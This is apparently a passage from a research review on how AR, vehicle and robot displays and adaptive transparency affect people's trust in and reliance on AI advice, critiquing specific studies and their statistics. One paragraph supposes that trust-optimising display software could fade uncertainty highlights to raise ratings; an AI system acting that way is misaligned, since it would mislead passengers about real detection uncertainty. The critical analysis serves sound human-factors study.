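The 2023 paper compared ways to draw an uncertain path. In its first study, 280 people each watched one of 13 versions of a simulated drive. Twelve versions showed paths as a line, a double line or a widening cone, with or without a change from blue to red and with or without fading. The thirteenth showed no paths. Trust, perceived safety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the versions, including the one with no paths.

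According to the abstract, colour conveyed uncertainty best, but the results do not show a clear advantage for it. Fading did make the display harder to understand. Colley and colleagues (2023) chose a coloured line for the next study partly because Kunze's group had recommended colour.

In the second study, 238 people watched nearly seven minutes of real footage with predicted paths, the car's planned path, both or neither. Showing the car's planned path raised trust from 3.4 to 3.7 out of 5, the opposite of the 2022 result. The later video showed a calmer town, used lines instead of arrows and showed paths generated by working software. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. Only one of the two studies supports a general claim that showing the planned path builds trust.

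Showing predicted paths raised ratings of the car's steering from 5.5 to 5.9 out of 7, and of its braking and acceleration from 5.2 to 5.7. Participants believed the car was automated, but a person had driven it during filming, and the researchers calculated the paths afterwards. The graphics therefore raised ratings of driving that they had not affected. They did not change ratings of how well the car could predict other vehicles' movements, although this was the ability they illustrated. The paper's claim that predictions improved perceived safety is also weak, because that effect was not statistically significant.

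Passengers may mainly want to know that the car has noticed a danger. In *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021) put 20 people in a virtual reality car that braked for a child, a blind person and a dog. One display circled the hazard in AR and added a short text, another gave a written warning on a head-up display, and a third lit up part of a light band in the hazard's direction. The fourth continuously coloured road users by how much priority the car gave them. All four raised trust and perceived safety compared with no display. They hardly differed from one another, though a study of 20 people could have missed moderate differences.

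### What changes after several days

People may at first find a flickering overlay alarming or interesting, and either reaction could fade. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch six eight-minute videos over three days, as if commuting to work each morning and home each evening. The display highlighted road users and showed whether the car predicted that pedestrians would cross, but it did not show the car's own path.

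| Rating | Day 1 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Predictability (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Extra practice made people more comfortable but did not change their mental workload or self-rated situation awareness.

Everyone saw the overlay, so the study cannot show that the overlay caused the rise. Three days of safe rides along the same route might have reassured people without it. Jansen and colleagues do describe an earlier study in which trust stayed level over five days of automated driving, but those participants were in a simulator and had other things to do.

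The same networks processed every video, so the software did not improve during the three days. The rise in trust made people's trust more accurate if they had started out too sceptical, but too high if they had started out about right. The ratings cannot show which happened, because no one had to decide when to intervene.

Participants had mixed reactions to unstable pedestrian detections and predictions. They also asked to see the car's intended path and to be able to intervene. Jansen and colleagues had already removed one cause of flicker by discarding near-duplicate outlines when the software detected the same pedestrian more than once. That kind of flicker is little indication of whether the car has detected the person. But if a designer smooths away all flicker, a pedestrian whom the software keeps losing will look as reliably detected as any other.

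Passengers can also check a highlighted detection against the street. Jansen and colleagues cite work by Woide and colleagues in which a display of detected vehicles built trust only when people could verify it, and trust fell when the display showed vehicles that were not there. But passengers can check a prediction only after a few seconds, by which time the car may already have acted on it.

In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of changing the display over three days. Their 74 online participants started with no display, a design by experts, a design of their own or one that software had adjusted to their ratings. The software varied 16 settings, including whether to show each layer and its opacity, from 10% to 100%. After showing each design, it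 collected ratings, including trust, perceived safety, mental workload and appearance, and used them to choose the next design.

After the first day, the researchers randomly assigned the participants who had a display either to keep their design or to have the software keep adjusting it. The groups' ratings had been similar on day one. Continued adjustment then improved trust, perceived safety, predictability, mental workload, appearance and acceptance. Random assignment makes this better evidence of causation than the 2025 study, but the groups were small. Each had about six people if the 74 participants were spread evenly over the six starting conditions and the five conditions with a display were each split in two.

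The software's targets included trust but not whether the trust was deserved. If passengers trust a steady picture more than a flickering one, such a system could learn to fade the highlights until the flicker is hard to see. Its ratings would improve, but passengers would lose a sign that the car's detection of a pedestrian was uncertain.

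## Advice placed in the scene compared with advice beside it

An operator who receives advice on a map has to work out which real door or vehicle each symbol stands for. Matching the view from above to the view ahead takes effort, and an operator short of time may have little attention left for judging the advice. AR can remove that step by drawing the advice on the door or vehicle itself. *XAIR* (2023), a framework for explaining AI output in AR, calls this an implicit display, such as a highlight around an object, rather than an explicit one, such as a pop-up window. If operators put the saved effort into judging the advice, they should accept more correct advice and reject more wrong advice when it appears in the scene rather than on a map.

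### Choosing a coffee machine through the walls

Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, tested this directly. Thirty-two people wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset stood at various points in a real two-floor building about 80 metres across. They had 20 seconds to decide which of four virtual coffee machines would get them a coffee soonest, using the formula

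time = walking distance ÷ 1 metre per second + 15 seconds × people in the queue.

For example, a machine that is a 30-metre walk away with three people waiting takes 75 seconds, while one 60 metres away with no queue takes 60 seconds. Each trial had one best machine, two in the middle and one worst.

Participants saw the options in an X-ray view or on a map, both shown in the headset. The X-ray view laid a full-size 3D model over the building, so that machines were visible through walls and floors, with human figures queuing at each. The map gave a flat plan of each floor, with symbols for the machines and queues. Each person did eight trials with each display alone and another eight with each display plus a suggestion from a simulated AI, which highlighted one machine without giving a reason or a confidence level.

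Liu and colleagues call the AI 75% accurate, counting a middling suggestion as half right, and they scored participants' choices the same way. In every eight trials, the AI suggested the best machine five times, a middling one twice and the worst once, so it suggested the best machine 62.5% of the time.

| Measure | Map alone | Map with AI | X-ray alone | X-ray with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for choices (0 to 1, median) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
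| Average time to answer | 11.8 s | 12.1 s | 13.8 s | 13.0 s |
| Over-reliance (trials out of 8) | – | 0.72 | – | 1.41 |
| Under-reliance (trials out of 8) | – | 0.84 | – | 1.63 |

Over-reliance here includes accepting a middling suggestion, and under-reliance includes rejecting one and choosing something worse. People made slower and worse choices with the X-ray view than with the map, but their confidence did not differ significantly between the two.

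The X-ray view did help participants know where the machines were. After each choice, the display disappeared and participants pointed to the machine they had chosen. The median error rate was 8% with the map and 0% with the X-ray view.

### Why the X-ray view led to worse decisions

Compared with the map, the X-ray view roughly doubled both over-reliance and under-reliance. Liu and colleagues conclude that it mainly caused over-reliance, based on a less useful comparison with someone choosing at random, who would over-rely in 0.75 of every eight trials and under-rely in 4.25. X-ray users over-relied more often than this and under-relied much less often.

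The X-ray view made people much worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones than the map did, but it didn't make them agree with the AI more often. With the X-ray view, they accepted about 47% of wrong suggestions and 67% of right ones, compared with 24% and 83% with the map. That gives a d′ of about 0.5 with the X-ray view and 1.7 with the map. These figures are approximate because they ignore the few trials that ran out of time and treat all under-reliance as rejection of the best machine. With either display, people chose the suggested machine in about 60% of trials. Greater trust alone wouldn't explain these results, because it would have led people to accept more right suggestions as well as more wrong ones.

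Agreement doesn't prove that the AI influenced a choice, however, because a person may reach the same answer alone. With the map, 22 of the 32 participants said they made their own choice before consulting the AI, and its suggestions had no significant effect on scores. The advice swayed participants more with the X-ray view. Compared with having no AI, their scores were 0.20 higher when the AI was right and 0.16 lower when it was wrong.

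It was reasonable for them to rely on the AI. They scored 0.66 on their own and the AI's suggestions scored 0.75, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. With the map, people scored 0.88 on their own and had good reason to overrule the AI.

In interviews, participants said the figures in a queue were hard to count because they overlapped. Distances were also hard to estimate, and some machines that looked close through a wall were a long walk away. Several people said the AI's suggestion was more convincing because it looked real and present in the building.

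The experiment best supports the idea that the X-ray view made the options harder to judge, because scores fell even without AI. It cannot separate the effects of miscounted queues, misjudged distances and unfamiliarity with the display. How near a machine looked probably misled some people. It gave no clue to the length of the walk, because all four machines in a trial were equally far away in a straight line. But there was little sign of a general shift towards judging by distance, since 14 people said they considered distance first with the map and 15 with the X-ray view.

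The evidence for realism as an explanation is weaker. Realism might explain why people found the AI convincing, but not why they chose badly without it, and the study did not test a less realistic version. Testing an X-ray view with a number above each machine instead of a queue of figures would help show how much the figures mattered.

Liu and colleagues also suspect that X-ray users thought less carefully. They subtracted the time X-ray users needed to find the first two machines and estimated that these users took 11.2 seconds to decide with AI, compared with 12.1 for map users. But they subtracted nothing from the map times, so the difference would disappear if finding two symbols on the map took about 0.9 seconds.

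The two displays differed in more than the position of the advice. The map showed all four options at a glance, while X-ray users had to turn around to find them. The results might have been different if the options had stayed on the map and only the AI's choice had appeared in the building.

### Showing what a robot can see

AR can also show a robot's limits on its body or in its workspace. People can see across more than 180 degrees, but the humanoid robot Pepper sees only about 54, so a person may ask it for a tool that is outside its view. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2026), 41 people assembled a model aeroplane using parts and tools on a table in front of Pepper. For each item, they either asked the robot to hand it over or said they would fetch it themselves, depending on whether they thought the robot could see it.

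In this decision, asking for an item the robot cannot see is over-reliance, and fetching one it could have handed over is under-reliance. Wang and colleagues report only the share of correct decisions, which does not separate the two errors. Participants wore a HoloLens 2, which showed either one of four indicators or none.

| Indicator | Correct decisions | Average time | Workload (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
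| None | 66% | 9.6 s | 24 |
| Deeper eye sockets on the robot | 85% | 11.0 s | 25 |
| Blocks beside the robot's eyes | 71% | 9.5 s | 23 |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.6 s | 23 |
| Blocks on the table at the edges of the view | 95% | 11.4 s | 20 |

Participants scored 66% without an indicator, close to the 62.5% they would have scored by assuming that the robot could see everything. They did best with blocks on the table, probably because the blocks showed the limits of the robot's view right beside the items. They took longer with the blocks than with the panels, and some spent time working out how the blocks related to the robot's eyes. Workload was low throughout and did not differ between indicators.

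The accuracy figures come from few decisions, because each participant made only one with each indicator they saw. About half the participants saw the panels and the other half saw the blocks on the table, so the difference between 81% and 95% is four wrong answers in one group and one in the other. The follow-up tests compared each indicator with guessing, not with the other indicators.

The panels were meant to block off the areas that the robot could not see. But on the see-through headset the tools stayed visible behind the panels, and some participants took the panels for beams showing what the robot *could* see. The four people who answered wrongly with the panels rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7 on average. Four is a very small group, but their answers show that a correctly placed graphic can still mislead someone without their noticing.

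Ratings of the robot reflect trust rather than reliance, so they are less informative than these decisions. In *Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action Framework* (2022), people rated a robot as more predictable and informative when the system combined AR with gaze tracking than when it had neither. Ratings of the combined system did not differ significantly from those of AR alone.

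### Information on the robots or at the edge of the screen

*Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* compared its four AR interfaces in a study of 18 students, who worked in pairs. Each pair had eight minutes to move six objects into a goal area, using tablets to direct nine real robots. The students did the task once with each interface.

Students rated the robots' status clearest when the information appeared on the robots, but understood their partner's intentions best with both this information and the panels at the edge. Effort was highest with no information and lowest with both placements. Frustration was lowest and overall trust highest with the panels alone, perhaps because students could ignore the panels until they needed them. Neither ratings of mental demand nor points scored differed significantly, though the researchers suggest that practice over the four games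 may have hidden any effect on scores.

The two displays also differed in content. Labels on the robots gave each one's heading and current task, while the panels showed which robots and objects were in use and listed other operators' last three actions. The panels may therefore have revealed more about a partner's intentions because of their content, not their position. The students also didn't have to judge any advice, so it is unclear whether their higher trust with the panels was deserved.

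### A headset compared with a phone

*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) compared a phone map with an augmented reality headset that gave the same information. Thirty people took part in a simulated search-and-rescue mission in a cluttered room. A robot dog explored ahead and identified places that needed attention, and the participants walked to each one and did a word puzzle there. Half used the phone, and the other half wore a Magic Leap 2 headset that showed a similar map in the corner and graphics in the scene. A red sphere hovered above the robot, visible even when furniture hid the robot, and arrows on the floor showed where it would go next.

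The researchers stopped the task three times to ask SAGAT questions about the robot and the surroundings. Just before the first stop, a remote-control car drove across the participant's path. Thirteen of the 15 headset users correctly identified where the robot was at that moment, compared with 7 of the 15 phone users. Headset users were not reliably better at understanding what the robot's movements meant or predicting what it would do, even though the robot's path was drawn on the floor. The headset also made no significant difference to awareness of the surroundings, such as the car, a low obstacle or a person walking in. Workload did not differ significantly, with mental demand at 58 out of 100 for the headset and 60 for the phone.

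Eye tracking suggests why people with the headset were no more aware of the room.

| Share of looking time | Headset | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 35% | 65% |
| Graphics in the scene | 28% | – |
| Physical surroundings | 30% | 29% |

The headset spared people from looking at the map, but they spent the time saved looking at the graphics. They agreed less strongly than phone users that the interface drew their attention away from the room (3.6 against 4.3 out of 5), but they spent no more time looking at the room. This undermines the argument that AR leaves more attention for checking, because operators who save effort on translation may spend it on the graphics instead. Qu and colleagues expect people to need fewer direct looks at the graphics as they gain experience, but tested only one session of about an hour.

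Graphics attached to a robot can also cover what a worker needs to read. *ARTOO-DARTU* (Fronk, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 34 people working with a small wheeled robot in a game that imitated picking stock in a warehouse. A HoloLens 2 showed the robot's position, condition and progress in a sphere 65 cm across that moved with it. For some participants, the graphics became fully transparent whenever they overlapped a real label or object. The information about the robot made work faster only with this fading. The paper gives the gain as 46%, but attributes it to the whole task in one place and to the parts that required seeing real objects in another. On those parts, people with fading were 61% faster than people without it.

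### Where something is and which option is best

The benefits of placing information in the scene are clearest when the operator needs to know where something is. In *Leveraging Augmented Reality for Improved Situational Awareness* (Nalamothu, Sontha and colleagues, 2024), one student watched drone video and helped a partner on the ground find a mock victim and a piece of evidence. Each pair tried both radio and AR, some starting with radio and others with AR. With AR, the student watching the video clicked on an object, and the partner's headset showed a tall virtual column at the object's position.

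When the victim lay behind one of many similar trees, the median search took 88 seconds with AR and 164 seconds by radio. When the victim was near a distinctive statue, which was easier to describe, it took 129 seconds with AR and 161 seconds by radio. Mental demand was lower with AR than by radio (46 compared with 63), as was effort (36 compared with 59), though participants felt they performed better by radio.

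The study tested only eight pairs, and radio is a weak comparison because it provides no visual information. A shared map might have produced much of the same gain. The markers were also a few metres off in some tests, and the error averaged 2.9 metres when the drone was at 30 metres. An error of that size hardly matters when looking for a person behind a tree, but it could matter in a crowd.

An operator can usually check a location marked in the scene easily by looking at it, unless it is behind a wall. *STARC* (2025) describes a system in which a robot scans a building and an AR view then shows responders the people hidden inside. Its developers tried it in an auditorium and in a tactical training centre with staged terrorists and hostages. The marks show responders where to be careful, but responders can't check who is there until they have a clear line of sight.

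Advice about which option is best is harder to check in the scene, because the best coffee machine looks like the others. To judge the suggestion, people had to compare four walking times and four queues, and they could not see all of this information from any one place in the building. A highlight on one machine shows where it is but gives no evidence that it is the best choice. A map puts the options side by side, so the operator can spot a better one.

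Good decisions often require both kinds of information. If everyone who pointed the wrong way in Liu and colleagues' experiment had walked to the wrong place and gained nothing, the map's score would have fallen from 0.88 to about 0.81 (0.88 × 0.92), still above the 0.70 for the X-ray view with AI. This estimate is rough because it multiplies two medians, but it suggests that participants' better knowledge of direction with the X-ray view would not have made up for their worse choices.

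Using each display for what it does best might avoid the trade-off. A searcher could compare exits on a map, choose one, and then follow a marker to it through the building. Liu and colleagues recommend smooth transitions between flat and embedded displays for this reason, although they did not test them. The order matters because if the AI's recommended exit is already highlighted when the searcher starts to compare, it may become the starting point for the decision, as several participants said it did with the X-ray view.

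## Who decides how much is shown: the operator, the designer or the system

A searcher who compares exits on a map and then follows a marker through the building needs the display to change partway through the task. The designer can fix the amount of information in advance, the operator can choose it during the task (an "adaptable" display), or software can change it automatically (an "adaptive" display). Most experiments on levels of explanation have used fixed displays, although some students using the FAR/SV drone display could set the camera opacity themselves.

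| Who decides | What they need to know | What the operator has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | What operators will usually need | Find the relevant part of the display | Too much detail for easy cases, or too little for hard ones |
| Operator | Whether more information is worth reading in this case | Decide and ask for it | The operator doesn't ask when the aid is wrong, or is too busy to ask |
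| System | The operator's current state, and how more information would change it | Keep track of a changing display | The system misjudges the operator, or hides something the operator was using |

When operators choose how much is shown, they have to decide whether to look at the aid's reasons before they know whether the aid is wrong. When software chooses, it may have access to the aid's confidence level, but it has to infer what the operator is thinking.

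### Letting people choose

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which students, again at a desktop monitor, did a version of the unmanned-vehicle task used to test confidence labels. The aid was right 80% of the time. Low transparency again showed only how the aid weighted each factor. High transparency added the aid's comparison of the vehicles and graphs of its calculations, where students could find mistakes such as failing to account for rain.

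Each student did 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high and 50 with a choice of level. The researchers expected choice to help because people who ask for information should read it more carefully. In the first experiment, students looked at the mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and chose a level before the advice appeared. In the second, students started with low transparency and could click for more at any time. The extra information appeared without delay and added little clutter.

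| | First experiment (73 students) | Second experiment (88 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Missions on which students chose high transparency | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

In the first experiment, students chose high transparency for missions they rated harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9 for the others). Mistakes on missions marked high-risk cost them more of their bonus, but they chose high transparency about as often on those missions (40%) as on low-risk ones (37%). Difficulty is not necessarily a good guide to when the aid needs checking, because the aid may get a hard mission right or fail to account for the rain on one that seems easy.

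Giving students a choice of transparency did not improve on fixed high transparency in either experiment. In the first, students accepted 92% of correct advice with fixed high transparency, 91% with a choice and 88% with fixed low. Neither d′ nor their rejection of wrong advice differed significantly. In the second, there was again no overall difference in either measure. Students decided faster with fixed high transparency than with fixed low, and their speed with a choice did not differ significantly from either. They trusted the aid more with a choice than with fixed low transparency, but not more than with fixed high.

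In the first experiment, students rated their workload higher after the missions with a choice than after a block that mixed low and high transparency at random. This does not show that choosing is more work than having high transparency throughout. In the second experiment, students rated workload after every mission, and the differences between the three conditions were not quite statistically significant.

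Letting people choose when to see the graphs may have helped little because high transparency itself helped little. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined these results with those of four earlier experiments, fixed high transparency helped people accept correct advice and decide faster, but did not help them reject wrong advice. If people miss mistakes even when the graphs are always on the screen, letting them open the graphs when they like may not help much.

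The result is more encouraging for displays with limited space. When students could choose whether to open the extra information, they did so on only about two-fifths of missions, but they accepted right advice almost as often as with fixed high transparency. The second experiment leaves some doubt, because fixed high transparency had a small advantage that was close to significant (p = .053).

Tatasciore and colleagues found only one earlier study of this kind. Its participants asked for more information in 68% of cases, and they decided faster and trusted the aid more than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order. Accuracy was similar. However, a compulsory sequence is slow, so it is easier to improve on than a display that shows everything at once.

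### Software that estimates trust and workload

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built software that sets the level of transparency automatically. They tested it in an online game on an ordinary screen. Participants searched 15 buildings per mission, half of which contained gunmen. Before each search, a robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour. Its advice was right 70% of the time. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour. In light armour it took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if there were gunmen inside.

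Low transparency showed only the robot's report and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed, and high transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

The software uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when the state that matters is hidden. Here the hidden states are the participant's trust and workload, each either low or high. For each building, the software takes these steps:

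1. It starts with a probability for each state. A new participant has an 87% chance of high trust and a 69% chance of high workload.
2. It predicts how each level of transparency would change those probabilities, given the robot's recommendation and whether its last one was right. Akash and colleagues estimated these changes from 196 people who had used all three levels.
3. It shows the level with the best expected reward, counting later buildings as well as this one.
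4. It records whether the participant accepts the advice and how long the answer takes, then updates the probabilities.

Suppose the software puts the chance of high trust at 80%, and the participant rejects the advice. In the fitted model, people with high trust reject advice 2.1% of the time and people with low trust reject it 99.7% of the time. The chance of high trust therefore falls to

(0.80 × 0.021) / (0.80 × 0.021 + 0.20 × 0.997) ≈ 0.08.

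A single rejection lowers the estimate from 80% to 8%. "Trust" in this model means little more than accepting advice, so it is closer to reliance than to the attitude that Lee and See describe.

The software estimates workload from response times, which average 0.7 seconds at low workload and 3.0 seconds at high workload. A three-second answer is about 30 times as likely at high workload as at low, according to the fitted curves. But a participant may also answer slowly because looking through seven images takes time, even if it isn't difficult.

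### When the policy shows more

The reward for each building is a cost in seconds with a minus sign:

reward = −[ζ × search time + (1 − ζ) × response time].

Search time includes any penalty for injury. The designer sets ζ, which is the weight on good decisions relative to quick ones.

If the robot recommends light armour, there is a 70% chance that the building is empty. Accepting the advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, and rejecting it takes 7. If the robot recommends heavy armour, accepting takes 7 seconds and rejecting takes an average of 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 23 = 17. Participants with only the recommendation to go on should therefore always wear heavy armour. The policy can save time by discouraging acceptance of light-armour advice and encouraging acceptance of heavy-armour advice.

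With equal weights (ζ = 0.50), the policy would treat these three participants differently:

- Ana has just accepted correct advice after a slow response, so the software infers high trust and high workload. The robot now recommends light armour. The policy shows the danger bar, because accepting wrong advice here could cost 20 seconds.
- Ben has just accepted correct advice quickly, and the robot now recommends heavy armour. The policy shows only the recommendation, since Ben will probably accept it anyway and more information could slow the answer.
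- Cara has just rejected advice, and the robot now recommends heavy armour. The policy shows the bar because it is the level most likely to restore Cara's trust.

With equal weights, the policy never shows the thermal images, because they slow participants down too much. At ζ = 0.91, a second of search time counts about ten times as much as a second of response time (0.91 ÷ 0.09). The policy then shows the images when the participant very probably has high trust, and it does so more often at ζ = 0.95.

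High workload can lead the policy to show more. People who were answering slowly were more likely to speed up with the bar than with the recommendation alone. Akash and colleagues suggest that the bare recommendation left them unsure what to do. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) instead proposes simpler explanations under high workload, lasting only two or three seconds. This proposal is compatible with showing the bar in the armour game, because people can read a bar at a glance.

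In the model, people with a given level of trust are equally likely to accept a given type of recommendation whether it is right or wrong. The policy can therefore make people more or less willing to accept light-armour advice in general, but it cannot account for someone who studies the images and accepts that advice only when the building is empty. Someone who did this perfectly would average 5 seconds of search time per building, compared with 7 for someone who always wore heavy armour.

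### Did the changing display help?

Akash and colleagues tested three versions of the policy in two further online studies, with 197 people in the analysis. Participants made the best decisions with fixed high transparency, but also took the longest to answer. The adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures, and moved closer to fixed high as ζ increased. At ζ = 0.91, people made better decisions than with fixed medium transparency but answered more slowly.

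The policies let a designer trade off speed against decision quality, but they did not beat the best fixed display on either. Showing the images for a random half of the buildings would probably also have produced results in between. The studies did not test this, so they do not show that estimating trust and workload was worthwhile.

Akash and colleagues also fitted one model to all participants and assumed that trust and workload do not affect each other. They estimated the model from missions in which the level of transparency was fixed, but the policy could change it from one building to the next. The software also requires feedback on whether the last recommendation was right, which may never be available to a drone's aid.

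*Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) extended the method to hands-off city driving, where people chose at each intersection whether to rely on the automation. The extended model also uses scene complexity and eye movements, which could help separate slow reading from hesitation.

### Asking people how much they trust the aid

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured trust directly by asking participants to rate it after every decision. The online participants answered written science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed written cases. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected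 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then varied the explanation. If trust was below 5 out of 10, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and if trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. They tested this rule on the science questions, using a real language model and 30 people in each group.

| When trust was very low or very high | No explanation | Explanation chosen by trust |
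|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 58% | 68% |
| Right advice rejected, low trust | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted, high trust | 56% | 42% |

These figures cover only cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed. In related experiments with a simulated AI, showing explanations every time was less useful than showing them only when the user's trust was low or high. Doctors who always saw supporting reasons made less accurate decisions than those who saw none. These experiments are stronger evidence for adaptive disclosure than the armour game, because the adaptive version did better than a fixed one.

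Extra time may explain part of the benefit. In the experiments with supporting reasons, people had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision whenever they appeared. In another experiment, a 10-second pause with no explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

The method also depends on frequent trust ratings, which a busy pilot could not give. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict trust from the history of the AI's answers and people's results, but their predictions correlated only moderately with the ratings (about 0.5 at best) and were poor at identifying moments of very high or very low trust. The armour software only has to predict whether people will accept advice, but a system that responds to trust as an attitude would need better evidence than this history.

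### Voluntary and forced handover

Software can also decide when to take over a task, which raises the same question of whether the operator should have to agree. Vogl and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators, who managed four simulated cockpit tasks on a desktop screen. Automation could take over any task when the estimated workload became too high, and hand it back when workload fell. With voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest the handover, and the pilot decided whether to make it. With forced handover, the software made the change and the pilot could not refuse.

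Each pilot spent ten minutes with every combination of handover method and display. Only the transparent display included the workload panel. The software calculated workload from the known demands of the tasks, so the experiment did not test whether the software could estimate workload from a pilot's physiological signals.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that pilots did best with the opaque display and voluntary handover. They recommend this combination as the default, with transparency available on demand. The study's average scores are stronger evidence for voluntary handover than for the opaque display.

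| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| System monitoring score (higher is better) | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Looking at the fuel task while it was automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

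The researchers' claim that the transparent display raised workload is weak. Multitasking and monitoring were both significantly better with that display, although the researchers say it made both worse. They had reversed the signs of these scores so that higher numbers meant more workload, then combined the measures using principal components, which are weighted sums whose direction is arbitrary. A reversed sign may therefore have led to the wrong conclusion. Average NASA-TLX ratings also hardly differed.

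The situation awareness results also don't match how they are described. Pilots understood the situation better with the opaque display but anticipated events much better with the transparent one, whereas Vogl and colleagues say that the opaque display improved both.

Voluntary handover raised average understanding from about 0.64 to 0.84. Some of this gain may come from pilots remembering their own decisions, since one question asked which tasks had been automated. Voluntary handover also improved scores on the radio task, but had no significant overall effect on workload.

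The researchers conclude that voluntary handover increased trust, mainly on the evidence that pilots spent less time looking at automated tasks. Trust questionnaires showed no significant difference. With voluntary handover, pilots may have automated a task only when they were happy to leave it alone, which would reduce their need to look at it. The experiment did not measure how well pilots distinguished right advice from wrong.

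Transparency on demand gave the students who chose between unmanned vehicles no advantage over fixed high transparency. Vogl and colleagues did not test it. Pilots with four tasks to manage might use it differently, either because they have more to gain from a clear display or because they are too busy to ask for information.

### What a headset would change

*The Effect of Augmented Reality Cues on Glance Behavior and Driver-Initiated Takeover* tested AR cues with eight people in a driving simulator. The cues highlighted pedestrians and vehicles as a partly automated car approached intersections. The researchers consider such cues a promising way to improve transparency, awareness and trust, but they compared driving with and without the cues and did not study who should control them. The experiments on self-selected transparency, the armour game, reported trust and handover did not use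 AR.

Removing detail at the right moment could be more useful on a headset than on a desktop, because a headset label can cover a real hazard. Suppose a label beside a parked van shows why an aid marked the van, and a cyclist appears behind the label. The headset could fade the label and keep a thin outline around the van. It would need to detect the cyclist, but not to estimate the operator's trust. A similar rule, which faded graphics when they overlapped real objects, helped people working with a warehouse robot.

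Adjusting the amount shown to the operator's mental workload would be harder. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) argues that the effect of an explanation depends on the user's changing mental state, because too little information hides errors and too much overwhelms the user. But response times on a headset would be a poor measure of that state, because an operator may also answer late when walking, turning or waiting for a clear view.

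Hiding detail also leaves the operator unsure why it is missing. If the headset removes confidence information when the operator is busy, the operator cannot tell whether the aid's confidence is high or the headset has hidden a low-confidence warning. The headset could instead keep a brief warning and remove only the longer explanation, with a small symbol to show that more is available.
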